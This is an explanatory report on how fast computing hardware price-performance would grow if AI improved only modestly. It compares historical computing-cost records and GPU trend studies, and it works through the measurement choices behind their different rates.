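# How fast computing hardware would get cheaper if AI improved only modestly

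## What the baseline assumes and how computing per dollar is measured

The price-performance of computing hardware is the number of arithmetic operations per second that one dollar spent on chips buys. It has risen throughout the history of electronic computers, though not at a steady pace, and people who forecast the course of artificial intelligence (AI) need to estimate how fast it will keep rising. Published estimates range from about 10% to about 50% a year. They differ partly because forecasters disagree about the future of chips, but much of the spread arises because forecasters measure different things or assume different futures for AI.

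### Why forecasters want a figure with no advanced AI in it

Training a large AI model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, and the number that a developer can afford is a simple product:

affordable computation = computation per dollar × dollars spent

*Transformative AI and Compute*, an essay series on forecasting the computation available to AI, describes this product as central to the timeline model that the researcher Ajeya Cotra drafted in 2020. The model also includes a term for better algorithms, which accomplish more with each operation. Someone who has estimated how many operations a certain kind of AI needs can then use the model to estimate the year in which a company or a government will be able to pay for them.

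Higher spending accounts for most of the recent growth in training computation. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimate that the cost of training the most computation-heavy models has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and they assume that chip price-performance has grown by about 38% a year. Together, these rates imply that training computation grows 3.3-fold a year, with nearly three quarters of that growth, on a logarithmic scale, coming from bigger budgets. But ten years of 2.4-fold growth would multiply a budget more than 6,000 times, and Cotra put the ceiling on spending at about 1% of the largest country's GDP. Once budgets approach such a ceiling, most further growth in computation comes from cheaper hardware.

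The baseline hardware trend should exclude any speed-up from AI systems that design chips. Otherwise, a forecast that powerful AI will arrive early would rest partly on the assumption that powerful AI was already there to help. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) contrasts Cotra's model with two later ones, Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE, which split software and hardware research into many tasks and model how AI automates them. Models that include this feedback explicitly also need a starting rate that excludes it, because otherwise they count some of the speed-up twice.

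### Three routes from AI to cheaper hardware

AI can change the price of computation by raising demand for chips, by helping the engineers who develop them, or by replacing those engineers. The baseline scenario assumes that AI improves modestly and remains a useful tool, so it helps engineers only a little and does not replace them. How much AI raises demand for chips requires a separate assumption.

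Replacing chip researchers with AI matters so much because it would create a feedback loop, in which better chips run more AI researchers, who design better chips. In the baseline, better chips don't add researchers, so the number of human engineers still limits the pace of research, however good their software becomes. A forecast has departed from the baseline if it implies that doubling the world's stock of computers would by itself nearly double the research effort behind the next generation of chips.

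It is harder to decide how much help from tools the baseline should include, because engineers have designed chips with software for decades. The processor in the H100, NVIDIA's leading AI chip of 2022, has 80 billion transistors (NVIDIA, 2022), too many to place by hand. Each generation of computers has helped design the next, so past trends already include a steady contribution from better tools. An AI assistant that writes test code or finds layout faults sooner fits the baseline if it contributes roughly as much as earlier improvements in tools did.

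Higher demand can lower or raise the price of computing. Chip sales pay for the next design and for new factories, and a bigger market spreads the fixed costs over more chips. But when demand exceeds supply, sellers can charge more. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by a research organisation that collects data on AI, identifies high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packaged with the processor, as perhaps the tightest constraint on production in late 2025. The same few companies make memory for phones, cars and game consoles, and the price of that memory rose too.

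Present demand for AI computing is very large. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to a summary in Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The developer Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Publications*. Developers spend this much partly because they expect AI to become far more capable soon. If it improves only modestly, its earnings may not justify the spending.

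A drop in demand would probably make chips cheaper at first. Cottier and colleagues estimate that an H100 costs about $5,300 to manufacture, excluding research, while buyers paid something like $30,000. Most of the price is therefore margin over manufacturing cost, and sellers could cut the price several-fold before losing money on each extra chip. Buyers would get that gain only once, but lower revenue would also fund less research, and the slower progress could last for years. A baseline forecast therefore needs an assumption about spending. The least dramatic one is that spending levels off near what a useful tool can earn. Continued growth at the 2024 to 2026 pace would be hard to reconcile with only modest improvement in AI.

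The baseline, in which AI stays a modest tool, is a reference case for comparing other futures, not a prediction. AI in 2026 is advancing fast and may well become more than a modest tool.

### Operations, number formats and tensor cores

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication of numbers in a computer. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a computer performs per second. Peak FLOP/s is the speed listed on the maker's specification sheet, usually in teraFLOPS, or trillions of operations per second.

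Computers store floating-point numbers in a form like scientific notation, with a sign, some digits and an exponent. The FP32 format uses 32 bits and holds about seven decimal digits, while FP16, FP8 and FP4 use 16, 8 and 4 bits. The H100 supports two versions of FP8. One uses four bits for the exponent and three for the digits, and the other uses five and two, which gives a wider range of sizes but less precision. Neural networks still work surprisingly well with such coarse numbers, and halving the bits roughly doubles a chip's speed. This can't continue for long. Epoch AI notes that common AI formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, with little or no room to go lower.

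Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. A tensor core is a circuit designed to do this. NVIDIA added tensor cores to its data-centre GPUs in 2017, with the V100. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip with many circuits working in parallel, originally for drawing images.) According to NVIDIA's preliminary figures, the H100 reaches 120 teraFLOPS at FP16 without its tensor cores and 1,000 with them.

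Specification sheets can mislead by a factor of two because makers often quote speeds that assume "sparsity", a feature that skips multiplications by zero where the zeros follow a set pattern. NVIDIA's H100 table lists 1,979 teraFLOPS for FP16 on tensor cores, but according to a footnote to the same figure in an NVIDIA datasheet, the speed without sparsity is half that. This "dense" speed, about 990 teraFLOPS, is the safer figure for ordinary training.

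Price-performance is peak FLOP/s divided by the price of the chip, so one chip at one price has several values:

| Number format on the H100 | Peak speed, dense (teraFLOPS) | FLOP/s per dollar at $30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| FP32, without tensor cores | 67 | 2.2 billion |
| FP16, tensor cores | 990 | 33 billion |
| FP8, tensor cores | 1,980 | 66 billion |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of thirty. Any growth rate that compares an old chip in one number format with a new chip in another includes some of this difference. Epoch AI appears to make such a comparison when it says the H100 provides seventeen times as much computation per dollar as the P100 from 2016. With FP16 on both chips, the ratio is closer to nine.

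Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) measures speed at FP32 and uses launch prices, converted to 2024 dollars with the US consumer price index. This conversion raises the measured growth because it increases older chips' prices relative to newer ones. With 3% inflation, growth of 25% a year before the adjustment becomes about 29% after it.

### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

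Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It doesn't describe speed or price, though people often use the name for any exponential growth in computing. Extra transistors make computation cheaper only if designers find a good use for them and the cost of making a chip rises more slowly than its transistor count. For a long time both conditions held. *Transformative AI and Compute* reproduces a chart in which the speed of ordinary processors keeps up with their transistor counts until about 2005 and then falls behind.

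Much of the explanation is Dennard scaling, a relation that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described in 1974. A switching transistor draws power proportional to C × V² × f, where C is its capacitance (roughly, the charge it must move for each volt), V the voltage and f the number of switches per second. If all its dimensions and its voltage shrink by a factor k, its capacitance falls by k, it can switch k times as often, and its power falls by k². Its area also falls by k², so a chip of the same size can hold k² times as many transistors, each k times as fast, and draw no more power than before. With k at 1.4, which doubles the transistor count, the chip can do about 2.8 times as many operations per second.

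This stopped working in the mid-2000s. At very low voltages, transistors leak current when they should be off, so designers could no longer reduce the voltage with each shrink. If voltage and switching speed stay fixed, shrinking transistors by a factor of k cuts the power each one uses only by k but fits k² times as many in the same area, so the chip runs hotter. Moore's law continued for years, but transistors no longer switched faster with each shrink. Designers instead used the extra transistors for more parallel circuits and for circuits specialized for particular tasks. GPUs and tensor cores came from this change, which is why the performance of AI chips could grow faster than their transistor counts.

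### What a dollar of H100 buys

A forecast of training runs needs a total of operations, whereas price-performance gives a speed. The bridge is FLOP per dollar, the operations that a dollar buys over the chip's working life:

FLOP per dollar = peak FLOP/s × utilisation × lifetime in seconds ÷ price

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a chip delivers. For example, an H100 with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (dense FP16, rounded up slightly) averages 3.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s at one-third utilisation. If it lasts four years, or 1.26 × 10⁸ seconds, it performs about 4.2 × 10²² operations. At a price of $30,000, that is about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar.

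None of the inputs is exact. Epoch AI gives the H100's release price as $34,000, which lowers the result to 1.2 × 10¹⁸. The utilisation of one third is Cotra's assumption, according to *Transformative AI and Compute*. Good training runs do better. The developers of BLOOM, an open language model, got 150 teraFLOPS out of NVIDIA A100 chips with a peak of 312, or 48%. But a chip sits idle for part of its life, so one third is a fair average over four years. The four-year lifetime is close to the median of 3.9 years that Epoch AI finds between the release of a leading chip and the last frontier model trained on it. The hardware seems to last about that long even on pessimistic assumptions. BLOOM's cluster of 384 chips had one or two failures a week, and Cottier and colleagues calculate that if every failure had destroyed a chip, the expected life would still have been 3.7 years.

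A chip on its own computes nothing. It needs a server around it, with ordinary processors, memory and links to its neighbours, and the servers need a network. Cottier and colleagues multiply the chip price by 1.64 for the server and by a further 1.23 for the network, and they find that energy averages 9% of the combined cost of hardware and energy. Applied to the H100, these factors give:

| Costs included | Dollars per chip | FLOP per dollar |
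|---|---|---|
| Chip alone | 30,000 | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| With the server | 49,200 | 8.6 × 10¹⁷ |
| With the network | 60,500 | 7.0 × 10¹⁷ |
| With electricity | 66,500 | 6.3 × 10¹⁷ |

The full figure is therefore less than half the chip-only figure. The server factor, an average over three older NVIDIA chips, is the least certain step. A cost breakdown for an H100 server implies a factor of about 1.4, which would give 8.1 × 10¹⁷ before accounting for electricity.

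The electricity line may be too high for this chip. The H100 draws up to 700 watts. Cottier and colleagues assume that GPUs average 75% of their rated power in training, and that a large company's data centre uses another 10% for cooling and power distribution. Over four years that makes about 20,000 kilowatt-hours. At an assumed 8 cents each, the chip's own electricity costs about $1,600, compared with the $6,000 implied by the 9% share. However, the $1,600 leaves out power used by the rest of the server, and the 9% is an average over many systems. Some of those systems use Google chips that cost Google only about $5,000 each, so energy is a larger share of their total cost. By either estimate, electricity costs little compared with the hardware.

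Other costs lower the figure again. Epoch AI lists storage, cooling, power delivery, the building and the land among the things a working data centre needs besides chips, and the table includes none of them except the power used for cooling. An hourly rental price covers all the costs, plus the owner's profit. When Cottier and colleagues priced the same training runs at cloud rental rates, the costs were about twice as high on average.

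These overheads change the level of FLOP per dollar, and they also change its growth unless they fall at the same rate as the chip's own cost. If every cost per operation falls at the same rate, FLOP per dollar grows as fast as price-performance. If only chips improve, the gain is much smaller. Chips make up 45% of the last line of the table, so if their cost per operation halved and the other costs stayed the same, a dollar would buy 29% more computation, compared with 100% more if every cost halved. The record is reassuring for electricity, at least, because Epoch AI finds that computation per watt and computation per dollar have improved at about the same rate.

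Peak FLOP/s is also an incomplete measure of how well hardware runs a trained model, because memory and the links between chips often limit that work. According to Epoch AI, an index that takes both into account shows capacity for running AI agents growing 4.6-fold in a year, while plain computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. These figures measure the world's total stock, not what a dollar buys, but they suggest that hardware's performance in some uses can improve faster than its FLOP/s.

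### Doubling times and growth rates

Some writers give a doubling time, others a percentage, and others the orders of magnitude (factors of ten) gained per year. At steady growth g a year, the doubling time is ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g). The conversions are:

| Doubling time (years) | Growth per year | Growth per decade |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 59% | 102-fold |
| 2 | 41% | 32-fold |
| 2.5 | 32% | 16-fold |
| 4 | 19% | 5.7-fold |
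| 7.5 | 10% | 2.5-fold |

The top row is close to a long historical average. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) reports that instructions per second per dollar have grown tenfold roughly every five years since the 1940s, doubling every 1.5 years. Cottier and colleagues use growth of 38% a year (written as 0.14 orders of magnitude in their paper), which means a doubling every 2.2 years. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives growth as a yearly multiple, so 1.4 means 40% a year.

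When a source gives both an annual growth rate and a doubling time, it is worth checking that they agree. Epoch AI describes the energy efficiency of leading chips as improving by roughly 40% a year and also as doubling about every 2.7 years, which is inconsistent. Efficiency growing 40% a year would double in about 2.1 years, and doubling every 2.7 years requires growth of only about 29% a year.

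Such gaps become large over a decade. A training run of 10³⁰ operations, far beyond what anyone could buy today, would cost about $710 billion at the chip-only H100 figure. Ten years of doubling every 2.5 years would bring that down to about $45 billion, roughly what Anthropic now spends on computing in a year. With a doubling time of 7.5 years, it would still cost $280 billion.

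## Price records from before the AI boom

Before about 2012, AI had almost no influence on which chips companies designed or what buyers paid for them, so price records from those years show how fast computing got cheaper without AI's influence. AI Impacts, a research group that studies when advanced AI might arrive, concluded that the amount of computation a dollar buys grew tenfold roughly every four years over the 25 years to 2015, or 78% a year. The group's *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) looked at recent years alone and found that a tenfold gain was taking 10 to 16 years, or 15% to 26% a year. After a decade, a dollar would buy 316 times as much computation at the old rate, compared with 4 to 10 times as much at the newer ones.

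### Computers from the 1940s to 2006

The economist William Nordhaus compiled the best-known long series in *The Progress of Computing* (2001), which gives prices and speeds for 107 devices, from a clerk adding by hand to the personal computers of 2001. Much of the data came from the roboticist Hans Moravec. No single test suits all these machines, so Nordhaus linked several, using addition and multiplication times for early devices and benchmarks (standard test programs) for later ones.

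For the price, he estimated the hourly cost of owning a machine, assuming 10% real interest, 30% depreciation a year and 2,000 hours of use a year. He added running costs and removed inflation with the consumer price index. On this measure, computing improved by about 55% a year from 1940 to 2001.

Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, repeated the exercise with 253 devices, using John McCallum's list for machines up to 2003. He switched to the GDP price index and cut depreciation to 10%. The lower depreciation rate reduces interest and depreciation together from 40% of a machine's price to 20%, which halves every machine's capital cost but barely affects the growth rate.

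Nordhaus gives his rates as natural logarithms, so a price that halves every year appears as a fall of 69%. Converted to ordinary growth in computation per dollar, his 2007 estimates are:

| Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | 57% |
| 1955–1965 | 53% |
| 1965–1975 | 44% |
| 1975–1985 | 24% |
| 1985–1995 | 110% |
| 1995–2006 | 84% |

In the 2001 version, the slowest decade was the 1960s, at 21% a year. With more machines in the sample, the slowest period became 1975–1985, and Nordhaus wrote that he could not settle when the slowdown happened or what caused it. Rates for single decades therefore depend a lot on which machines are in the sample.

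Estimates of growth also depend on the benchmark. Nordhaus's main index of computing performance per constant dollar grew 86% a year between 1992 and 2002. When he scored PCs from the same years with WorldBench, a magazine's test of everyday software, he got 68%.

Nordhaus's use of whole-computer prices matters less than one might expect, even though a forecast of AI hardware needs chip prices. In late 2005 a Pentium 4 processor cost $218 and the Dell PC containing it cost $809. Nordhaus calculated that if computation accounted for all of a 1965 computer's price but only a quarter of a 2005 computer's, leaving out the extras would raise average growth over those forty years from about 57% to 62%.

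Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated hardware trends for a 2008 roadmap on simulating a human brain. AI Impacts reports that they also used McCallum's list, with prices in 2007 dollars. They found that instructions per second per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years, or 51% a year. FLOP/s per dollar, measured with LINPACK, a benchmark that solves large systems of linear equations, grew tenfold every 7.7 years (95% confidence interval 6.5 to 9.2), or 35% a year. Neural networks mostly perform floating-point arithmetic, so 35% is arguably the better long-run comparison for AI, though people quote it much less often than the faster figures.

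The rate of a factor of ten every four years comes from comparing these studies with two other sources: a dataset by Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber that runs to 2014, and a table on Wikipedia. In the most recent period each covers, all four sources show a factor of ten every 3.5 to 4 years. But the sources overlap, as two of them use Moravec's data and AI Impacts suspected that the others drew on similar material.

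Only Muehlhauser and Rieber's dataset and the Wikipedia table go past 2002, and both have problems. Muehlhauser and Rieber seem to have covered only ordinary processors, and progress in their data appears to slow sharply in the last few years. The Wikipedia table has few citations, and its 2015 price was less than a tenth of any that AI Impacts could find. So the evidence for 78% a year is good for the 1980s and 1990s but fairly weak after that.

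### What AI Impacts found in 2017

The researchers wanted to know whether the old trend still held. This required better data than measuring the original trend had. An error of one order of magnitude hardly matters in a series that rises by fourteen, but it would obscure six years of change. They concentrated on GPUs because they were substantially cheaper per operation than ordinary processors, cloud rental or supercomputers.

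One of their two datasets came from Wikipedia. It contained peak FP32 speeds and launch prices for Nvidia and AMD GPUs and Intel's Xeon Phi processors. As far as they could tell, these were the makers' recommended prices. They judged by eye that the cheapest chips' speed per dollar had grown by between half an order of magnitude in eight years and a full order of magnitude in ten years, which gives the range of 10 to 16 years for a tenfold improvement.

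The other dataset came from Passmark, a company that publishes benchmark scores and current prices. The researchers retrieved old copies of its page listing the 50 most cost-effective GPUs. They tracked the chip at the 95th percentile because the top scores appeared and disappeared in a way that looked like errors. Scores per dollar doubled every 3.7 years, which is equivalent to growing 21% a year, or tenfold in about 12 years.

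Progress did not slow within either dataset between 2011 and 2017. If GPUs had left the old trend, they had done so earlier.

### Why processors slowed in the mid-2000s

The best evidence on timing comes from CPUs (central processing units), the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers. In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) extended Nordhaus's work to 2022 with scores from SPEC, an industry body whose benchmarks run real applications. They matched the scores to chip prices from three websites, adjusted the prices with the GDP deflator, and estimated a separate trend for each of three periods.

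They chose 2005 as the first dividing line because Dennard scaling ended around 2004. With clock speeds stalled, designers put several processors, called cores, on one chip. Extra cores help with work that splits into parallel pieces but do little for a single task whose steps must run in order. SPEC measures both, as throughput (tasks finished in a given time) and as the time to finish one task. Coyle and Hampton publish their rates as base-10 logarithms, so the 26% in their table for early floating-point throughput means growth of 82%. Their estimates for computation per dollar become:

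| SPEC benchmark | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integer throughput | 80% | 29% | 12% |
| Floating-point throughput | 82% | 27% | 10% |
| Integer, single task | 29% | 15% | 6% |
| Floating-point, single task | 43% | 21% | −13% |

Growth falls after 2005 in every row, and the drop is statistically significant in all but the integer single-task figures, which are too noisy. The throughput rates for 2000–2005 are close to the 84% that Nordhaus found for 1995–2006, which is some evidence that the two studies measure the same thing. But the early period is short, and the 95% interval for its integer throughput growth runs from 59% to 103%.

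Coyle and Hampton write in their abstract that the decline in cost has slowed since the mid-2010s "but not earlier". That doesn't match these estimates, but it does match the paper's figures for speed alone, since throughput kept improving at about its old pace until 2015.

If throughput per chip grew as fast as before while throughput per dollar grew much more slowly, then prices must have stopped falling or started to rise. The end of Dennard scaling explains well why single tasks stopped getting faster. But it explains the slower growth in throughput per dollar only if extra cores cost more to provide than extra clock speed had, or if sellers raised their margins. The SPEC data can't distinguish between these two explanations.

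The drop in the last row may have other causes. Coyle and Hampton suggest that AI and similar work increased demand for processors with good floating-point performance, and that pandemic shortages added to the pressure on prices. So even for CPUs, the years after 2015 don't reliably show what progress would have been without AI.

### How much of the slowdown comes from measurement

AI Impacts acknowledged that its older and newer rates came from somewhat different measures, which might explain part of the gap. The older series mostly track whole computers running instructions, while the newer figures track GPUs doing FP32 arithmetic. Coyle and Hampton avoid this problem by tracking only CPUs, and they still find a large drop in the rate, so the slowdown in CPUs is real.

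Hardware as a whole may not have slowed as much as CPUs did. When buyers move work from CPUs to cheaper GPUs, they get a one-off gain that appears in neither the CPU trend nor the GPU trend. Coyle and Hampton also fitted trends to the GPU data behind Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price performance*, which found faster progress than AI Impacts did. They got growth of 39% a year before 2015 and 21% after it, when the CPU benchmarks averaged only 3%. When they combined the two types of chip, growth after 2015 was 4% a year if GPUs made up 5% of computing by 2022, and 21% if they made up 50%. Nobody has good data on that share. But for AI, which runs mostly on GPUs and similar chips, the CPU rate is too pessimistic.

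The number format matters even more. AI Impacts found that double-precision (64-bit) performance per dollar had made no progress in five years and had even got worse. The researchers set this result aside because makers seemed to be giving up double precision to improve single precision, which their customers used more. That's reasonable, but the same argument soon applied to single precision. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) covers 13 years of peak GPU speeds, excluding the cost of running the chips, and gives three answers:

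| Operation measured | Years for a tenfold gain | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Single precision (FP32) | 17 | 15% |
| Half precision (FP16) | 10 | 26% |
| Half precision, fused multiply-add | 5 | 58% |

A fused multiply-add multiplies two numbers and adds a third in one step. Tensor cores do this for whole blocks of numbers at once, so the 58% probably includes most of the gain from adding them. Buyers training neural networks did get that gain, but makers can add tensor cores only once, and they did it because of AI. The FP32 rate leaves out the gain, while projecting the fastest rate forward assumes a similar redesign every few years. I expect the underlying rate for AI work to lie between the two.

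List prices seem to be a smaller problem, at least before 2017. The Passmark data used current prices and scores from running the chips, yet the result of 12 years falls within the range from launch prices and peak speeds. AI Impacts describes no adjustment for inflation, but US inflation averaged only about 1.5% a year over the period, so adjusting would add one or two percentage points to the growth rate. AI Impacts also noted that the price of one cloud server fell from $1.17 an hour in April 2015 to $0.62 in October 2017, which implies that computing per dollar grew 29% a year. It gave this little weight because cloud computing had recently cost around a hundred times as much as other ways of buying computation, so the price cut may have had little to do with hardware costs.

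The researchers also had to leave out many machines that had no listed price, and they checked only a few of the launch prices. Some benchmarks gave substantially different scores for the same machine after an update. The researchers warned that their search for errors was biased. They kept getting unbelievable results and looking for the mistake, so the errors they missed were likely to be ones that produced believable results. It's hard to say which way this pushed the estimate, but if the old trend seemed believable to them, the bias would have hidden a slowdown rather than created one.

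### What the records show about a world of modest AI

These records show that computing can get cheaper very quickly without help from AI. Computing power per dollar grew by 84% to 110% a year between 1985 and 2006. But that happened while Dennard scaling still worked, and a forecaster can't assume that anything similar will replace it.

The decade from 2005 to 2015 is a closer match for the baseline because Dennard scaling had ended and AI was still a tiny part of the market. CPU throughput per dollar grew 27% to 29% a year. Estimates for GPUs range from about 15% to 39%, depending on the dataset and the exact years. A modest-AI future would still differ from that decade in at least two ways. Even modestly useful AI would create chip demand that did not exist in 2010, which would pay for more research, but transistors are now closer to their physical limits.

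The starting year changes the answer because the rate has changed so much. In Coyle and Hampton's floating-point throughput figures, average growth to 2022 is 32% a year from 2000, 20% from 2005 and 10% from 2015. A longer record isn't necessarily a better guide, since it averages over more periods that worked differently. The latest decade can also mislead. Someone in 1985 who extended the previous ten years would have forecast 24% a year, just before the fastest decade in Nordhaus's series. The choice between starting in 1985 and starting in 2005 depends on whether one expects something as good as Dennard scaling to turn up.

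## Specifications and list prices of GPUs from 2006 to 2025

Nvidia and its rivals began selling GPUs that could run general programs around 2006, soon after Dennard scaling ended. The GPU record therefore leaves out the very fast improvement before 2005, and it covers the type of chip that most AI runs on. Epoch AI fitted trends to this record in 2022 and 2023 and found that FLOP/s per dollar grew 26% to 40% a year, depending on the sample. In 2026, researchers at MIT revised those estimates using only Nvidia's data-centre GPUs and got 41% a year for FP16 and 31% for FP32. The FP16 figure includes a large gain from the arrival of tensor cores in 2017, and growth since then looks closer to 30%.

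### The two Epoch AI studies

For its 2022 study, Epoch AI merged two older lists of GPUs, one of 223 chips from a research organisation called the Median Group and one of 413 from a 2019 paper by Sun and colleagues. It removed duplicates and all GPUs from before 2006, when makers seldom published FLOP/s. That left 470 GPUs from Nvidia, AMD and Intel, released up to 2021. Epoch AI then fitted exponential trends to the whole list and to several parts of it. All rows of the table except the last use FP32.

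| Sample | GPUs | Doubling time (years) | Growth per year | 95% interval for growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All GPUs | 470 | 2.46 | 33% | 29% to 36% |
| Best value in each month | 57 | 2.95 | 26% | 22% to 31% |
| Used in machine learning | 26 | 2.07 | 40% | 25% to 57% |
| All with FP16 figures | 91 | 2.30 | 35% | 21% to 51% |

The machine-learning row seems the most relevant to AI, but its interval is wide, and Epoch AI doubted that its trend reflected better hardware alone. Researchers used the 26 GPUs in this sample to train well-known models. The older GPUs were of middling value for their time, while the newer ones were among the best available. If laboratories became pickier, the sample would show faster improvement than the hardware itself. Epoch AI preferred a doubling time of about 2.5 years and thought that anything below 2 or above 3 years was implausible. That range is equivalent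 to an improvement of 26% to 41% a year.

Epoch AI also found no significant difference between the FP16 and FP32 trends. AI Impacts had found a faster trend for FP16 fused multiply-add, but Epoch AI distrusted it because it rested on nine data points. Epoch AI gives that trend as a doubling every 1.8 years, or 47% a year, though AI Impacts' own round figure of tenfold in five years implies 58%. The FP16 interval in the table runs from 21% to 51%, which includes 47%, so Epoch AI's comparison could easily have missed a real difference.

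Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) covers 47 chips used for notable AI models between 2010 and 2023, including Google's TPUs. Google rented out its TPUs instead of selling them, so Epoch AI estimated their prices from cloud rental prices, assuming that the provider kept 40% as profit. For most other chips, it used launch prices adjusted for inflation. FP32 operations per dollar doubled every 2.1 years across the 33 chips with a usable price, or grew 39% a year (90% interval: 27% to 54%). This rounds to 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, the rate that Cottier and colleagues assumed. The 2022 estimate of 40% is similar but only weak confirmation, because both samples consist of hardware from well-known AI projects and probably overlap a lot.

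### The MIT study

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) collects specifications for 102 GPUs, from the Tesla C870 of 2007 to the B300 of 2025. It argues that Epoch AI gave too much weight to chips that few AI developers use, even though Nvidia has over 90% of the data-centre GPU market.

Launch prices could be found for only 68 of the 102 GPUs. Nvidia usually announces no retail price for its best data-centre GPUs, and large customers negotiate their own deals, so a "launch price" is partly theoretical. The B300's price is an estimate based on the price of a system that contains several GPUs. Epoch AI faces the same problem in its hardware database and fills in prices from news coverage and price archives.

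The MIT researchers fitted an exponential trend to each measure, in nominal dollars (that is, without adjusting for inflation). The growth rates per dollar are:

| What a dollar buys | Growth per year | Growth per year with sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 operations per second | 40.8% | 49.7% |
| FP32 operations per second | 31.3% | 39.6% |
| Memory size | 9.0% | – |
| Memory bandwidth | 7.8% | – |

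Few training runs can use sparsity, so the dense rates are the better guide.

Del Sozzo and colleagues show their 90% intervals only in a chart, but the sample size and R², the share of the variation that the fitted line explains, allow a rough reconstruction. In a straight-line fit to n points, the slope divided by its standard error is √(R² × (n − 2) ÷ (1 − R²)). For FP16 per dollar, n is 68 and R² is 0.90, so this ratio is about 24 and the 90% interval is roughly 38% to 44% a year. The same method gives about 7% to 11% for memory size and 6% to 10% for bandwidth. Del Sozzo and colleagues used a different type of standard error, so their intervals will differ somewhat. All these intervals assume steady growth, which describes the FP16 series poorly.

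Del Sozzo and colleagues published the first version of the paper in January 2026 and changed little in the revision. The estimated doubling time went from 1.44 to 1.43 years for FP16 speed and from 1.69 to 1.67 years for FP32 speed.

They also fitted a trend to the fastest GPU of each year. The FP16 speed of those chips grew 69% a year, faster than the average, but their prices rose 23% a year. Their FLOP/s per dollar therefore grew only about 38% a year, more slowly than in the full list, so buyers who always choose the newest flagship seem to pay a premium. Epoch AI's "best value" sample, selected for the lowest price per operation rather than the highest speed, also improved more slowly than the full list.

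### Why the rates differ: chips and prices

The MIT rate for FP32, 31%, is close to the 33% that Epoch AI found for all GPUs in 2022. They agree only because two large differences cancel out:

| Trend | Growth in speed | Growth in price | Growth in speed per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI 2022, FP32 | 35% | 2% | 33% |
| MIT, FP32 | 51% | 15% | 31% |
| MIT, FP16 | 62% | 15% | 41% |

The 2% follows from the other two numbers in its row. The MIT rows don't multiply out exactly because a third of those GPUs have no known price.

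Most of the 470 GPUs in Epoch AI's data are ordinary graphics cards, and their prices barely rose. Prices in the MIT sample range from $1,300 to $55,000, and the GPUs at the top of that range are much bigger. For example, Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, which came out in 2024, join two pieces of silicon so that they work as one chip, and the MIT researchers count the pair as a single GPU. Growth in speed per chip therefore includes growth in the amount of silicon in each chip. Dividing speed by price removes at least some of this effect.

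The data-centre sample is the better match for AI, but its prices include Nvidia's margin, which for the H100 was several times the manufacturing cost. If AI demand has raised that margin since 2007, the manufacturing cost per operation has fallen faster than the price. In the baseline scenario, Nvidia would have less reason to keep raising its margin, so price-performance could grow a little faster than it did in this sample for the same rate of technical progress.

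Inflation can't explain why the MIT rate for FP16 is higher than Epoch AI's rates. US consumer prices rose about 2.5% a year from 2007 to 2025, so adjusting for inflation would raise the MIT rate to about 44% and widen the gap. For leading data-centre GPUs, Epoch AI divides the price of a complete eight-GPU Nvidia server by eight and adjusts it with a producer price index for the data industry. A consumer price index is more useful for forecasting AI budgets because it measures what else the buyer could have bought with the money.

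Del Sozzo and colleagues also compare their results with work by the economist Martin Baily and his co-authors, who studied all classes of Nvidia and AMD GPUs at FP32 and left out tensor cores. Baily's group found that the price of a teraFLOPS fell by about 24% a year. The MIT paper presents this as very different from its own findings, and the separate rates for speed and price are. But a price that falls 24% a year means that a dollar buys 32% more each year, nearly the same as the MIT figure for FP32. (Baily's group also gives 23% growth in speed and a 1% fall in price, which together imply only 24% growth per dollar, so its percentages may need some care.)

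None of these studies weights chips by sales, so a GPU that sold few units counts as much as a best-seller. A later sales-weighted estimate by Epoch AI gives 49% a year from 2023 to 2025.

### Why the rates differ: tensor cores

The largest disagreement is over how quickly speed at FP16 has grown. Rahman estimates 36% a year in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* and describes tensor cores and special number formats as additional improvements. The MIT researchers get 62% because their series uses the speed of ordinary circuits until tensor cores become available and the speed of tensor cores afterwards.

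They pool ordinary circuits and tensor cores because the two compete for space on the chip. Nvidia has made room for more tensor cores by removing other circuits. Double-precision speed peaked with the H100 in 2022, and the B300 has so few double-precision circuits that AMD's rival chip is about 63 times as fast at that work. A trend for ordinary circuits alone would show this as a lack of progress, even though AI developers benefited. Pooling is the right choice for estimating what a past AI budget could buy, but it is less suited to forecasting because the gain from replacing other circuits with tensor cores comes only once, as does the gain behind AI Impacts' fastest rate.

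The MIT series also mixes number formats. It uses FP32 speeds for older chips because Nvidia's GPUs had no FP16 circuits before 2016. Those circuits and the tensor cores introduced in 2017 together raised FP16 speed roughly tenfold. Epoch AI compared formats on the same chip and found that tensor cores at FP16 were about 8 times as fast as FP32 on average, and 15 times as fast on the H100. At the FP32 trend's pace of one doubling every 2.3 years, an eightfold gain would have taken about seven years.

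Growth of 40.8% a year multiplies price-performance by about 470 over 18 years. If one redesign accounted for a factor of ten, the remaining factor of 47 came from all other improvements, which is growth of 24% a year.

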